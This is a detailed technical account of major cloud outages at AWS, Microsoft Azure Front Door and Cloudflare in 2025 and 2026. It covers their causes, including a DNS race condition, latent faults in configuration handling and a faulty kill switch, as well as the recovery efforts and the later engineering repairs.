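Many of Amazon's other services depend on its database service, DynamoDB. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up its numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). Software constantly updates the addresses because DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, which spread requests among its servers. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, this software deleted all the addresses in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. The outage that followed disrupted Snapchat, the doorbell company Ring and many other services (OPB, *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services*, 2025).

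AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the software has two parts. A Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should receive. Three Enactors, in separate zones, apply the plans through Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. All three do the same work, so that updates continue if one or two fail.

Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, transcribes a talk in which Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, described what went wrong. The Enactors use a lock so that only one at a time can update an address. An Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. That night one Enactor was unlucky several times in a row and fell far behind. The failure then took four steps:

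1. Before it began, the delayed Enactor had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. This was true at the time, and the Enactor did not check again.
2. While it waited, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The delayed Enactor finally got its turn at DynamoDB's main address for the region, and replaced the new plan with its old one.
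4. The second Enactor had finished its updates and was cleaning up, which meant deleting plans much older than its own. It deleted the old plan that had just come into use, and the addresses disappeared with it.

This is a race condition, a fault that takes effect only when events happen in a particular order. Howard said a test might run a million times without producing that order. After the outage, the team built a mathematical model to explore all the states the system can reach. The model showed that the original design was correct and that later code changes had introduced the race. To catch the race with a model, the team would have had to check the model against the code after every important change.

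### Why the automation could not repair it

The record stayed empty because the Enactors could not apply the next plan, which would have filled it. Every update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could roll back quickly, and Route 53 had to make both changes or neither. Because the current plan had been deleted, there was no plan to point to, and every update failed.

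Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five reliability measures that contributed to the outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. Each was a sensible protection against a failure Amazon had foreseen. Having three Enactors did not help because all three needed the same missing plan.

The engineers had practiced for cases in which updates stopped, but many of their repair tools relied on a working Enactor. They also needed 15 minutes to find the one alarm, among hundreds, that pointed directly to the cause. They identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25. Some customers had to wait until 2:40 because their systems kept using the stored empty answer until it expired.

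The same software ran in every Amazon region, so the race could have happened anywhere. Amazon switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide, finishing at about 5:38 a.m. This kill switch was much safer than most because existing addresses kept working while the automation was off, so Amazon could leave it off for days rather than rush the repair. The team had validated a fix by October 22 and installed it in one region by October 24 and in the rest by October 28.

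Howard also said that most new plans made routine changes that could have waited hours. With fewer plans, the race would never have occurred. Amazon could send routine changes through a slow, staged route and keep a fast one for emergencies, but the fast route would then get so little use that nobody could be sure it would work when needed.

### What crossed the regional boundary

When Amazon was planning its second region, in Ireland, it considered running its storage service S3 as a single worldwide system, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018). It decided to keep its regions separate, which helped contain the October 2025 outage in Northern Virginia. DynamoDB kept working in every other region, and customers with copies of their tables there could still use them, although changes were slow to replicate to and from Northern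 Virginia.

Google and Amazon each ran copies of their own faulty code across their regions. All of Google's regions failed because they all received the data that triggered the fault. Amazon's fault was triggered by an accident of timing within one region, so only that region failed.

Some effects still spread because services elsewhere depended on Northern Virginia. AWS manages users and permissions for all its commercial regions from a single control plane there. Other regions can check permissions without it, but some customers outside Virginia could not sign in to Amazon's management website. Redshift, a data analysis service, had a defect that made it look up users' groups in Virginia, so some customers in every region could not run queries for an hour and a half. AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* explains that creating or deleting an S3 storage area anywhere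 in the world also depends on Virginia, where Amazon checks that each name is unique.

Customers had built similar dependencies. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) notes that applications spread over several regions could still fail if they needed data or coordination from Virginia.

Amazon's support website moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account details began returning invalid responses, which locked out legitimate customers. Amazon had designed the website to bypass this system if it failed to respond, but not if its responses were invalid.

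Within Northern Virginia, nothing limited the fault to a smaller group of customers. Parts of DynamoDB were already divided into cells, but its DNS management was not. Amazon used one plan for the whole region because that made capacity easier to manage. It is now giving each cell its own DNS name and DNS management, so that a bad plan would empty only one cell's record. Customers have to update their software before they can use the new names, so the change is slow for such a widely used service.

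### Twelve more hours

AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m. on October 20, nearly 12 hours after engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses. More than 80% of the outage therefore came after they had removed its original cause.

Much of the delay involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. Machines that were already running stayed healthy, as Amazon's principle of static stability requires, but customers could not start new ones. EC2 can start a virtual machine only on a physical server on which its management software holds a lease. The software uses DynamoDB to renew these leases every few minutes, so they gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and it queued new attempts, a condition AWS calls congestive collapse.

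A hypothetical example shows how this can stop all progress. Suppose the software can process 100 lease attempts a minute, each attempt expires after ten minutes, and 5,000 servers need a lease. In the first ten minutes, 1,000 servers succeed. The other 4,000 attempts expire, and their replacements join the back of the queue. If the software doesn't discard expired attempts, it spends the next 40 minutes processing them, and by then the replacements have expired too. The software stays busy, but no more servers get leases. If engineers empty the queue and admit only 100 servers a minute, the remaining 4,000 get their leases in 40 minutes.

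Amazon's engineers did roughly this, working carefully because they had no established procedure. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting some of the management servers, which emptied those servers' queues. Every physical server had a lease by 5:28 a.m.

The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines. From 6:21 to 10:36, new machines could start but had to wait for a working network connection. Amazon's load balancers began using some of these machines before their connections were ready. Health checks alternately failed and passed, so the load balancers kept removing capacity and putting it back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 engineers turned the failover off, and the connection errors stopped.

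muratbuffalo (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, treats the DNS fault as only the trigger, and links the wider outage to research on metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. Restoring the last known good configuration does not end such a failure. Operators also have to reduce the load until the system can catch up.

Recovery is hard to test, because a healthy service almost never has to restart everything at once. Amazon is adding tests of lease recovery. It is also adding a limit on incoming work based on queue length, and a cap on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks. Google's engineers also held back traffic during a recovery in October 2026, after a power failure shut down one zone of its London region. Power returned to the data halls at 12:20 a.m. Pacific time, but the engineers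 waited until 3:45, after most of the storage had recovered, before gradually letting traffic return.

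## Azure Front Door, October 2025: a fault that passed every health check

Nine days after Amazon's database lost its addresses, Microsoft's Azure Front Door had a worldwide outage. Microsoft had sent the trigger through several stages with a health gate at each one, whereas the trigger in the CrowdStrike and Google outages reached every machine without a staged rollout. Azure Front Door passes visitors' requests to websites and applications, keeps copies of their pages close to users and filters out attacks. It runs at more than 210 "edge" sites, and many of Microsoft's own services depend on it.

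### One customer's change on its way to every site

A visitor to any customer's website may arrive at any edge site, so every site holds the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that different kinds of change roll out at different speeds. New software takes two to three weeks to reach the whole fleet. Shared security data, such as lists of suspicious addresses, changes daily, with more than 12 hours of bake time. Customers' own settings used to reach every site in five to ten minutes, which is normal for this industry. Both October failures began with customers' settings.

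Suppose an online shop changes the rule that determines which of its servers receives a request. Before the outages, the change went through these steps:

1. Front Door's control plane accepted the change and translated it into metadata that the edge servers could use.
2. A protection system called ConfigShield sent the metadata to a small pre-canary group, then to a canary group, then to larger and larger groups of sites. It waited about a minute between stages and checked errors and delays, including those at earlier stages.
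3. On each server, a master process loaded the new configuration.
4. The master passed it to the workers, the processes that handle visitors' requests. New requests used the new configuration, while requests already in progress finished with the old one.
5. The server reported success, and ConfigShield could move on.
6. The master freed the memory that held the old configuration.

The last step was asynchronous and ran in the background after the server had reported success. When a rollout finished, ConfigShield also saved a snapshot of the configuration as the last known good version, to be used for automatic rollback.

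### October 9: a cleanup that bypassed the safeguard

In early October, Microsoft was moving some customers to a new version of the control plane. One customer's sequence of operations made that version produce faulty metadata. ConfigShield blocked the metadata before it harmed anyone, and Microsoft stopped using the new version, according to the company's preliminary review, which Boltrics (2025) reposted.

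The faulty metadata was still stuck in the system. At 7:30 UTC on October 9, engineers began a manual cleanup that bypassed ConfigShield. The metadata moved to the next stage, where it triggered a latent fault in the data plane and crashed servers as they loaded it.

ThousandEyes (2025) saw problems from about 7:40. According to Microsoft's timeline in *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), customers were first harmed at 7:50, and the company's monitoring detected the loss of servers at 8:13. At the worst point, about 17% of requests failed in Africa and 6% in Europe. Front Door automatically sent traffic to the remaining sites, which became overloaded and slow. Availability recovered by 12:50, and speed returned to normal by 16:00.

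A cleanup that changes data the servers read is also a content update, though engineers can easily think of it as just maintenance. Microsoft has since changed its tools and procedures so that cleanups go through the same stages and health checks as customers' changes.

After this outage, Microsoft also planned to make crashed servers recover faster, with a target date of March 2026, but the next outage came 20 days after this one.

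### October 29: the crash came after the rollout

On October 29, a sequence of customer changes, made across two versions of the control plane, again produced metadata that the edge servers could not handle. The changes themselves were valid. Microsoft's tests had missed the problem because they did not cover every feature across different versions. Microsoft's final review, reprinted in Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025), gives the times:

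| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | A customer's change produced the faulty metadata |
| 15:36 | Pre-production servers loaded it and stayed healthy |
| 15:39 | Most edge sites had it |
| 15:41 | The pre-production servers began to crash |
| 15:43 | ConfigShield stopped all configuration changes |
| 15:45 | Servers were crashing at edge sites worldwide |

In the final cleanup step, the master counts the remaining references to each old configuration so that it can free the memory once there are none. A latent fault in this counting crashed the master about five minutes after the new configuration had loaded. By then, every server had reported success and the rollout was over.

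The servers' health reports were correct when sent, but the servers had not finished processing the change. An early account, quoted in InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage*, blamed a software defect that let the change bypass validation. The final review instead reached the more worrying conclusion that the safeguard had worked as designed.

A stage can catch a delayed fault only if the stage lasts longer than the delay. Here the delay was about five minutes and each stage lasted about one, so the pre-production servers crashed roughly two minutes after most of the world had received the change. If ConfigShield had held each change in pre-production for six minutes, it would have caught this fault before production. But a fault with an hour's delay would still have got through, and customers would strongly object to waiting an hour for every change.

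The outage lasted from 15:41 until 00:05 the next day. It disrupted Microsoft 365 and many Azure services, and SpaceDaily reported problems at Xbox, Alaska Airlines and Costco. Front Door's internal DNS servers ran at the same edge sites, so some customers' addresses also failed to resolve. Some customers couldn't open a support case online or by phone.

### Why rollback was not a quick remedy

ConfigShield used the same health reports to decide whether a rollout could continue and whether the result was safe to save. When the reports were misleading, both safeguards failed. The faulty metadata became part of the last known good configuration before the first server crashed.

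Microsoft still had older snapshots but chose not to use them, citing system stability. An older snapshot would also have undone other customers' recent changes, such as a rule one of them had just added to block an attacker. Instead, engineers removed the problematic settings from the latest snapshot by hand. They began editing it at 17:10 and sending it out at 17:40, and it was available to every edge site by 17:50.

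That was just over two hours into the outage, and customers waited more than six hours after it. Having a perfect snapshot ready from the start would therefore have saved about two hours at most. The rest of the delay came from restarting the servers.

When the master process crashed, it took down all the workers on its server. Each server kept a local cache of configurations already converted into a form the workers could load quickly, which let it recover in about an hour. On October 29, a defect in the recovery process discarded the cache, so each server had to fetch and convert every customer's configuration again. This took about 4.5 hours, according to Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) in *Azure Front Door*. If a server held configurations for 300,000 customers, each would take only about a twentieth of a second, but the server had to finish them all before it could serve anyone.

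Engineers also returned traffic gradually, because the first sites to recover would otherwise have received more than they could handle. They moved it by hand from 18:30 and switched back to automatic traffic management at 20:20.

### Making faults appear before a server reports success

Microsoft fixed the specific defects behind the October 9 and October 29 outages, but those fixes would not prevent an outage caused by another defect. The two faults were different, so fixing the first did nothing about the second. The broader repairs are meant to contain any configuration that crashes a server.

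Microsoft's most direct repair was to make configuration processing synchronous, so a server now finishes all work on a new configuration, including cleanup, before it reports success. Faults that were previously delayed now appear immediately. Tiwari and colleagues expect any crash caused by incompatible metadata to show within 10 seconds at each stage. Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the bake time between them, which helps catch faults that are delayed for other reasons.

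Microsoft then added a process called the Food Taster to every server. It receives no customer traffic and exists only to load each new configuration before any other process on the server does. If it succeeds, it returns "Config OK", and the master and then the workers load the same configuration. If it crashes, the server rejects the change and continues to serve customers. A fault that the Food Taster catches should therefore affect no customers, unlike one caught by a canary, which exposes a few customers to a new configuration to protect the rest.

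The more closely the Food Taster resembles the master, the more reliably it will crash on a configuration that would have crashed the master. The same similarity makes ordinary spares, such as NATS's backup computer, useless against latent faults, but it helps here because the Food Taster receives each input first.

It handles no requests, so it could miss a fault that needs both a new configuration and a particular kind of traffic. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that some latent faults appear only with a specific combination of traffic or configuration changes. It would also let through a configuration that causes trouble only on a later date.

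Microsoft therefore also changed what happens if a bad configuration gets past the Food Taster and crashes the master. The workers now keep serving customers with the last known good configuration, although they can't accept new changes until the master recovers. Amazon's virtual machines similarly keep running when their control plane fails. With this change alone, the October 29 fault would probably have stopped configuration changes without taking customers' websites offline.

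Other repairs aim to reduce the number of faulty configurations. Microsoft planned to test changes across several control-plane versions by February 2026, and to add fuzzing, which automatically generates large numbers of strange or invalid inputs. Fuzzing is useful here because both faults needed an unusual sequence of operations that a human tester was unlikely to try.

### Recovering without rebuilding everything

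Microsoft aims to recover any edge site, or all of them, within about ten minutes in the worst case. A single crashed worker already recovers in less than a second. Restarting a whole server was the harder problem, and it took longer with every customer who joined the service.

Previously, some kinds of crash made a server treat its entire cache as unsafe. Now the server keeps its cache after a crash and checks each customer's configuration when loading it, discarding and rebuilding only those that fail. This fits the risk much better, because one customer's bad configuration is no reason to distrust hundreds of thousands of others. Operators can still order a complete rebuild if they suspect wider damage.

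Keeping the cache reduces recovery from 4.5 hours to about one hour. To cut it further to ten minutes, Microsoft planned to stop loading every customer's settings at startup. A server would first load settings for the customers usually active at its site, using a list that a machine learning system prepares from past traffic. For every other customer, it would record only the customer's domain names and where to find the settings. A worker would load those settings when a request for that customer arrived. Recovery time would then depend on the number of customers active at a site rather than the total number of customers. Microsoft expected to finish this in April 2026.

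Loading on demand also limits blast radius, since most sites would never load an inactive customer's bad configuration. Tiwari and colleagues expect the harm to stay within a single worker when someone does request it. But a fault in loading may now not appear until that first request, long after the rollout has ended. The Food Taster reduces this risk because it has already tried the configuration once.

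### The price in speed

The safeguards made changes to Front Door much slower. Microsoft blocked all customer changes during the outage and lifted the block on November 5, a week later. After that, a change took about 45 minutes to reach every site, compared with five to ten before the outage. By March 2026, with the Food Taster in place, Microsoft had reduced this to about 20 minutes and was aiming for 15 by the end of April.

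Customers who make several changes wait longer. According to Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, a new change waits in a queue until the previous one has finished, so two in a row take about 40 minutes. A company that breaks its website with a bad setting may therefore have to wait for that setting to reach every Front Door site before its rollback can begin.

Clearing outdated pages from Front Door's stores is also slow. Customers can submit up to 100 addresses at a time and must wait about 20 minutes between batches, so clearing 256 pages takes about an hour. In February 2026, one customer asked on Microsoft's support forum whether to switch to Amazon's competing service. Venkatesan S (2026), a forum moderator, replied that there was no official date for a return to the old speed, and suggested giving each new version of a file its own address so the old one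 wouldn't need clearing.

Security changes raise the same difficulty as CrowdStrike's content updates. On November 17, 2026, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Java that could let attackers run code on a company's servers. Microsoft's *azure front door*, a collection of articles about the service, advises customers who can't update Java immediately to add firewall rules. Those rules are customer settings, so they have to pass through every stage while attackers may already be trying to exploit the flaw.

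The slower rollout still seems worthwhile for most customers. If it adds 20 minutes to the time a customer needs to correct its own bad setting, the customer would have to make about 25 such mistakes to lose as much time as in an outage like the one on October 29, which lasted 8 hours and 24 minutes. The slower rollout is less worthwhile for a company that often needs to block attacks quickly. A separate fast route for emergency firewall rules would help such companies, but it would need its own safeguards, since both outages began with changes that looked routine.

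Microsoft runs a separate fleet for its own critical services that uses day-old configuration, which leaves a day to detect a bad change elsewhere before it reaches them. Customers can't simply do the same, because their new settings would take a day to go live. Microsoft advises those with critical applications to assume that Front Door can fail and to prepare another route for their traffic.

### Drills

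Since late 2025, Microsoft has tested the repairs by deliberately causing failures. In January 2026, engineers gave Front Door faulty customer configurations. The Food Taster crashed as intended, the system halted the update within about five seconds, and customer traffic was unaffected. In February, they simulated a complete Front Door outage, and Microsoft's critical services switched to their alternative routes without interruption.

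Engineers also crash master processes in test environments to check that the workers keep serving requests, that a local version of ConfigShield engages within 10 seconds, and that the recovery tool restores normal operation in the expected time. Other drills simulate failures in several regions at once. Tiwari and colleagues report that the drills have exposed some unusual cases, but they don't give a measured recovery time for a full restart, which would matter most because restarting took up most of the October outage.

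The January result is good evidence that the Food Taster can contain a configuration that crashes it. But the engineers chose a configuration they expected to crash the Food Taster, so the result can't show how often a real faulty configuration would.

### Smaller cells

The largest remaining repair is to divide Front Door into what Microsoft calls micro-cells. On October 29, one customer's metadata could crash servers everywhere because every site loaded it. With micro-cells, only the servers assigned to that customer would load it, so the others would keep working even if the fault passed every health check.

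Customers share servers so densely at edge sites that Tiwari and colleagues consider separate hardware or virtual machines for each one impractical. Microsoft instead planned to divide the service with several layers of sharding at the point where traffic enters, so that no customer's settings or traffic could harm another customer.

In March 2026, Microsoft still expected to finish the cells in June. It had said that the third article in its series on the repairs would cover them, and it had published that article by November. It remains unclear whether all customers now benefit from the cells.

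### Later outages at Microsoft

No comparable real failure seems to have tested Front Door's repairs since. Azure had several large outages in 2026, but they began outside Front Door. In July, for example, Azure services in the western United States failed for five hours after someone accidentally removed routes from network equipment (Cooter, 2026, *Microsoft's Californian outage*).

Some of these outages involved health checks that returned wrong results. On February 2, an automatic job mistakenly blocked access to files that new virtual machines need when they start. Microsoft had designed the job to proceed region by region, but a defect in its health assessment let the error spread quickly to many regions, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026).

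On September 29, an overly strict health check made an outage worse. A service behind Azure's AI models in Sweden restarted any of its instances that could not connect to a database. When a surge of requests used up the connections, healthy instances failed the check and restarted, which left even fewer to handle the load. Customers had trouble for more than five hours before engineers removed the database connection from the check. The service recovered 18 minutes later.

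The next day, the opposite error disrupted gateways that link companies' private networks to Azure. These gateways run in pairs, and an update is supposed to restart one only when the other is working. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), restarted gateways counted as healthy before they had loaded their configuration, so the update restarted their partners. Because the control plane was overloaded, some pairs had no working gateway. After trying to fetch a configuration for about 30 minutes, the gateways automatically loaded the last known good copy from their own storage and reconnected. Unlike Front Door's snapshot in October 2025, that copy was sound. Microsoft plans to correct the health check by March 2027.

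## Cloudflare, 2025–2026: a kill switch that caused an outage, and the repairs

Like Azure Front Door, Cloudflare passes visitors' requests to its customers' websites and filters out attacks. It estimates that about 20% of websites use it, according to Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025). In late 2025, Cloudflare had two worldwide outages within 17 days. Each began when a configuration change reached the whole network without a staged rollout, and the second change was a kill switch.

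### November 18: a file that grew too large

Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. The model considers about 60 traits of a request, called features. A file lists them, and Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every server, so that it could react quickly to new bots. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains how this went wrong:

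1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed permissions on the database that produces the file. Users could already read certain underlying tables, and the change made those tables show up in listings as well.
2. The query that builds the file asked for the columns of a table by name, without saying which database it meant. It had always returned one set of columns. Now it also returned a second set from the underlying tables, so the file filled up with duplicates.
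3. Cloudflare's systems sent the larger file to the whole network.
4. The proxy, the program that handles visitors' requests, had room for at most 200 features. The new file exceeded this, and the code had no way to handle the error, so the proxy crashed.

(Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but going from about 60 features to more than 200 would be more than a tripling.)

The first errors appeared at 11:28. Axios (2025) reported that the affected sites included Canva, Politico and DownDetector, which people use to check whether other sites are down.

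The limit of 200 was sensible because it capped the bot model's memory use, but an oversized file should not have been able to stop all traffic. Cloudflare's programmers trusted the file because their own software produced it. The company has since promised to check such files as strictly as it checks customers' input.

### Why the engineers suspected an attack

The network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare was changing the database permissions gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had run the query. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside its network, then went down too. This was a coincidence, but some engineers took it as a sign that someone was attacking both. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks, and they feared this was another.

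The staged rollout of the permissions therefore made the fault harder to diagnose and did not limit the blast radius. Even the first updated part of the database could produce a file that would go to every server worldwide. If engineers had updated 10% of the database and waited an hour, the query would have run 12 times, with a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of producing at least one bad file. The change would probably have passed a health gate on the database, because the database was working correctly. Staging a change limits the blast radius only if the first group's output also stays within a small group.

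The engineers first focused on a storage service that was returning many errors. They settled on the bot file as the trigger at 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors. By 14:24 they had stopped producing new files and tested an old one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, but some services took until 17:06 to recover. Restoring the last known good file took about 53 minutes, so a rollback prepared in advance could have ended the outage much sooner, although finding the trigger had taken more than twice as long.

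### December 5: the kill switch

In early December, researchers disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall could inspect only the first 128 KB of a request's content, and engineers began raising the limit to 1 MB to protect as many customers as possible. During the gradual rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch.

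According to Cloudflare (2025), each firewall rule has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs a second set of rules and collects the results. The testing tool used an execute rule to try out experimental rules on real traffic. The kill switch made the proxy skip this rule, as intended. But when the proxy later put together the results, it still tried to read the second set's output. That output did not exist, so the proxy returned an error instead of the customer's page.

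This fault had been in the code for many years. Engineers had used the kill switch in several earlier incidents, and on December 5 they followed the written procedure. But they had never used it on an execute rule before, so its earlier successes didn't show that it would work on one. Testing the switch on each of the few common action types in a test environment would have exposed the fault.

The switch's instructions went through a configuration system without staged rollout and reached every server within about a minute. From 8:47 to 9:12 UTC, about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed. The outage affected only customers who used both an older version of the proxy and a set of firewall rules that Cloudflare manages. Automatic alarms went off after three minutes, and reversing the change took about one minute. Engineers identified the problem soon after the change, but Cloudflare's own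 security systems kept some of them from reaching the tools they needed to fix it, according to *Code Orange* (2025), the company's repair plan.

Engineers had rolled out the larger inspection size in stages because it affected customers' traffic. They believed the testing tool did not, so turning it off seemed harmless. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, points out that Cloudflare had already promised after November to fix its configuration files, but that staging every global change could take months. Cloudflare had also promised after November to add more global kill switches.

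Cloudflare's configuration system is a better explanation than chance for two outages so close together, since it did not roll out changes in stages and could turn almost any bad setting into a worldwide outage. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) warns against reading much into the timing, because random events often cluster. For example, if 12 plane crashes a year happen at random, the chance of exactly one in each month is only about 1 in 19,000. That argument is weaker for outages as rare as these. Cloudflare's previous outages on this scale were in July 2019 and June 2022. Even if such outages happened at random once every two years on average, the chance of another within 17 days would be about 2%.

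### Two proxies that failed on different days

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, written partly in Lua, to a new one written in Rust. Both proxies did the same job, so the outages were a small natural test of software diversity.

| Date | Old proxy | New proxy |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 | Served pages, but gave every request a bot score of zero | Crashed and returned errors |
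| December 5 | Returned errors to customers with the managed rules | Worked normally |

Cloudflare credits the December result to Rust's strict checks, which make programmers handle values that may be missing. But the November crash was in Rust code, where a programmer had used "unwrap", a function that stops the program if an operation has returned an error. The two results are therefore stronger evidence for running two different programs than for using either language.

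The protection was only partial, because in November both proxies received the same bad file and handled it wrongly. Customers on the old proxy who had chosen to block bots also blocked many human visitors. But the old proxy's wrong bot scores did less damage than a crash, so at 13:05 engineers moved two internal services to an older version of the proxy. This reduced errors half an hour before anyone had settled on the cause.

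Most customers could not benefit from this because each was on only one of the proxies. Cloudflare will also lose this diversity once everyone has moved to the new proxy, unless it keeps maintaining both.

### How fast should an emergency control be?

On July 2, 2019, a badly written firewall rule used up the processing power of Cloudflare's servers (Cloudflare, 2019). Traffic fell by as much as 82%, according to the publisher Packt. Engineers ended the outage with a global kill switch that turned off all the managed firewall rules at once. The rule had skipped the usual release stages and reached every server because Cloudflare wanted to counter new vulnerabilities as quickly as possible, as Willison (2019) explains in *Friday, 12th July 2019*.

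A kill switch that takes 40 minutes to prepare and deliver, like Google's in June 2025, leaves customers without service for most of that time. Cloudflare's took about a minute, but a fault in it could break the whole network just as quickly.

How quickly a kill switch should roll out depends mainly on how much harm is already happening. If a share *h* of traffic is failing and staging the switch would take *d* minutes, the harm from staging is *h* × *d*. The harm from skipping the stages is, on average, *q* × *H* × *T*, where *q* is the chance that the switch itself has a fault, *H* is the additional share of traffic that fault would break, and *T* is the time it would take to undo.

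If Cloudflare had lost 82% of its traffic, as it had at the worst point in 2019, taking five minutes to stage the rollout would have lost the equivalent of 4.1 minutes of its entire traffic. A faulty switch could have broken at most the remaining 18%, which over 25 minutes would have lost the equivalent of 4.5 minutes. Staging would therefore have been worthwhile only if the switch was more than 90% likely to fail.

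In December *h* was zero, because the network was healthy and the engineers were turning off a tool that nobody needed. Waiting five minutes would not have harmed customers. If the switch had gone first to servers handling 1% of traffic, only about 0.3% of all traffic would have failed, and the alarms would probably have gone off before the next stage.

This suggests giving a kill switch two speeds and reserving the fast one for when widespread harm is already under way. Choosing a speed is harder with a new vulnerability, because attackers may be doing harm that nobody can measure yet. CrowdStrike faces the same difficulty with its content rings. But the December switch did not itself protect anyone from the React vulnerability, so even this argument for speed did not apply.

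### Staging configuration with Snapstone

Cloudflare put other work aside for a project called "Code Orange: Fail Small", and completed it in spring 2026. Before the project, Cloudflare released software first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, with automatic rollback, but it released configuration changes without these safeguards. According to Cloudflare, the system that distributed configuration changes could reach 90% of servers within seconds, which the company considered useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

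The main repair is a tool called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the health of the servers and rolls back automatically if something goes wrong. Teams could do this before, but each had to build much of it for itself, and many did not. Snapstone can handle a data file like the one in November or a single setting like the one in December. When engineers find another risky kind of configuration, they can add it without building a new release system. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some still do.

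Cloudflare also wrote mandatory programming rules, which AI systems enforce when they review code. One rule bans "unwrap" outside tests and build scripts. Cloudflare believes these rules would have stopped both faults before release. This is convincing for the November fault, because the new proxy was recent code. The December fault was many years old, so reviewers would have found it only if they had also reviewed existing code.

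### Fail stale, fail open or fail closed

Cloudflare's teams also reviewed what each product should do when it receives configuration it cannot use. There are three main choices:

- *Fail stale*: keep using the last known good configuration.
- *Fail open*: let traffic through without the feature that has failed.
- *Fail closed*: block the traffic.

Cloudflare now prefers to fail stale. If a server received another oversized bot file, it would reject the file and keep the old one. If it had no old one, it would fail open, and visitors would reach the website without a bot score. For bot detection, this is better than an outage, since a feature list a few hours old still catches most bots.

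Failing stale also helps with faults that begin at other organizations. On May 5, 2026, the operator of Germany's .de domain published broken security signatures, which made millions of web addresses unreachable. Cloudflare reports that its public DNS service reduced the effect by still giving out older answers.

This approach fails if the old configuration is also faulty, as Azure Front Door's was in October 2025, or if the program can't detect that the new one is bad. In December the kill switch's setting was valid, and the fault appeared only when the proxy processed a request, so a server would have had no reason to reject the setting. Snapstone would be the main protection against a repeat.

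Failing open would be dangerous for permission checks, as at Google. Cloudflare's Access product checks who may use a company's internal applications. During the November outage it failed closed, so people who could not log in saw an error page instead of the application.

Failing open can also expose public websites to attack. In November some customers temporarily routed visitors around Cloudflare to get their sites back online. According to a summary in Krebs on Security's *Tag Archives*, security experts said this may have amounted to an "impromptu network penetration test", because these sites had relied on Cloudflare to block attacks. Cloudflare expects to let customers choose whether some services fail open or closed, which makes sense because a news site and a bank would probably choose differently.

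### Customer groups and emergency access

Cloudflare has begun to run independent copies of some services for different groups of customers, much like cells. One copy of Workers, its service for running customers' programs, serves only customers on the free plan and receives each new version first. Cloudflare started more than 50 Workers releases this way in one week. It expects a bad release to harm only a small share of free customers before an automatic rollback. But free customers probably use fewer features than large companies do, so a fault in a feature for large companies might not appear until later stages of the release.

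The project also dealt with the risk of a network outage locking Cloudflare's staff out of their tools, because they log in through the company's own security products. This delayed them in reaching the switch that ended the 2019 outage, according to Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019). The problem recurred in both 2025 outages. In November, many customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed.

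Cloudflare previously gave only a handful of people emergency access, with few tools. It has since built backup ways to log in to 18 key services. On April 7, 2026, more than 200 employees practiced using them in a drill. A separate team rehearsed giving customers updates at regular intervals. Practice matters because people rarely use these backup routes, so faults can go unnoticed for a long time, as they did in the kill switch. Each route also gives attackers another possible way in, so Cloudflare has to guard it as carefully as the normal login.

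### February 2026: an outage from the repairs

Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, to Cloudflare. Cloudflare announces to other networks that it will accept traffic for these addresses, and if it withdraws the announcement, nobody can reach the addresses. Staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked. Cloudflare considered this risky, so its engineers wrote a task to automate the removals as part of Code Orange.

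The task was supposed to request a list of prefixes waiting for deletion. Its request included the right option but left the value blank, and the system that held the list treated this as a request for every prefix. On February 20, 2026, the task began deleting them all (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). Engineers had tested the steps that a customer would take, but not the task running by itself.

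The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that rate, 22 a minute, it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. There was no health gate to stop the task, but it worked through the list gradually, which gave people time to notice and kept the damage to about a quarter of the prefixes.

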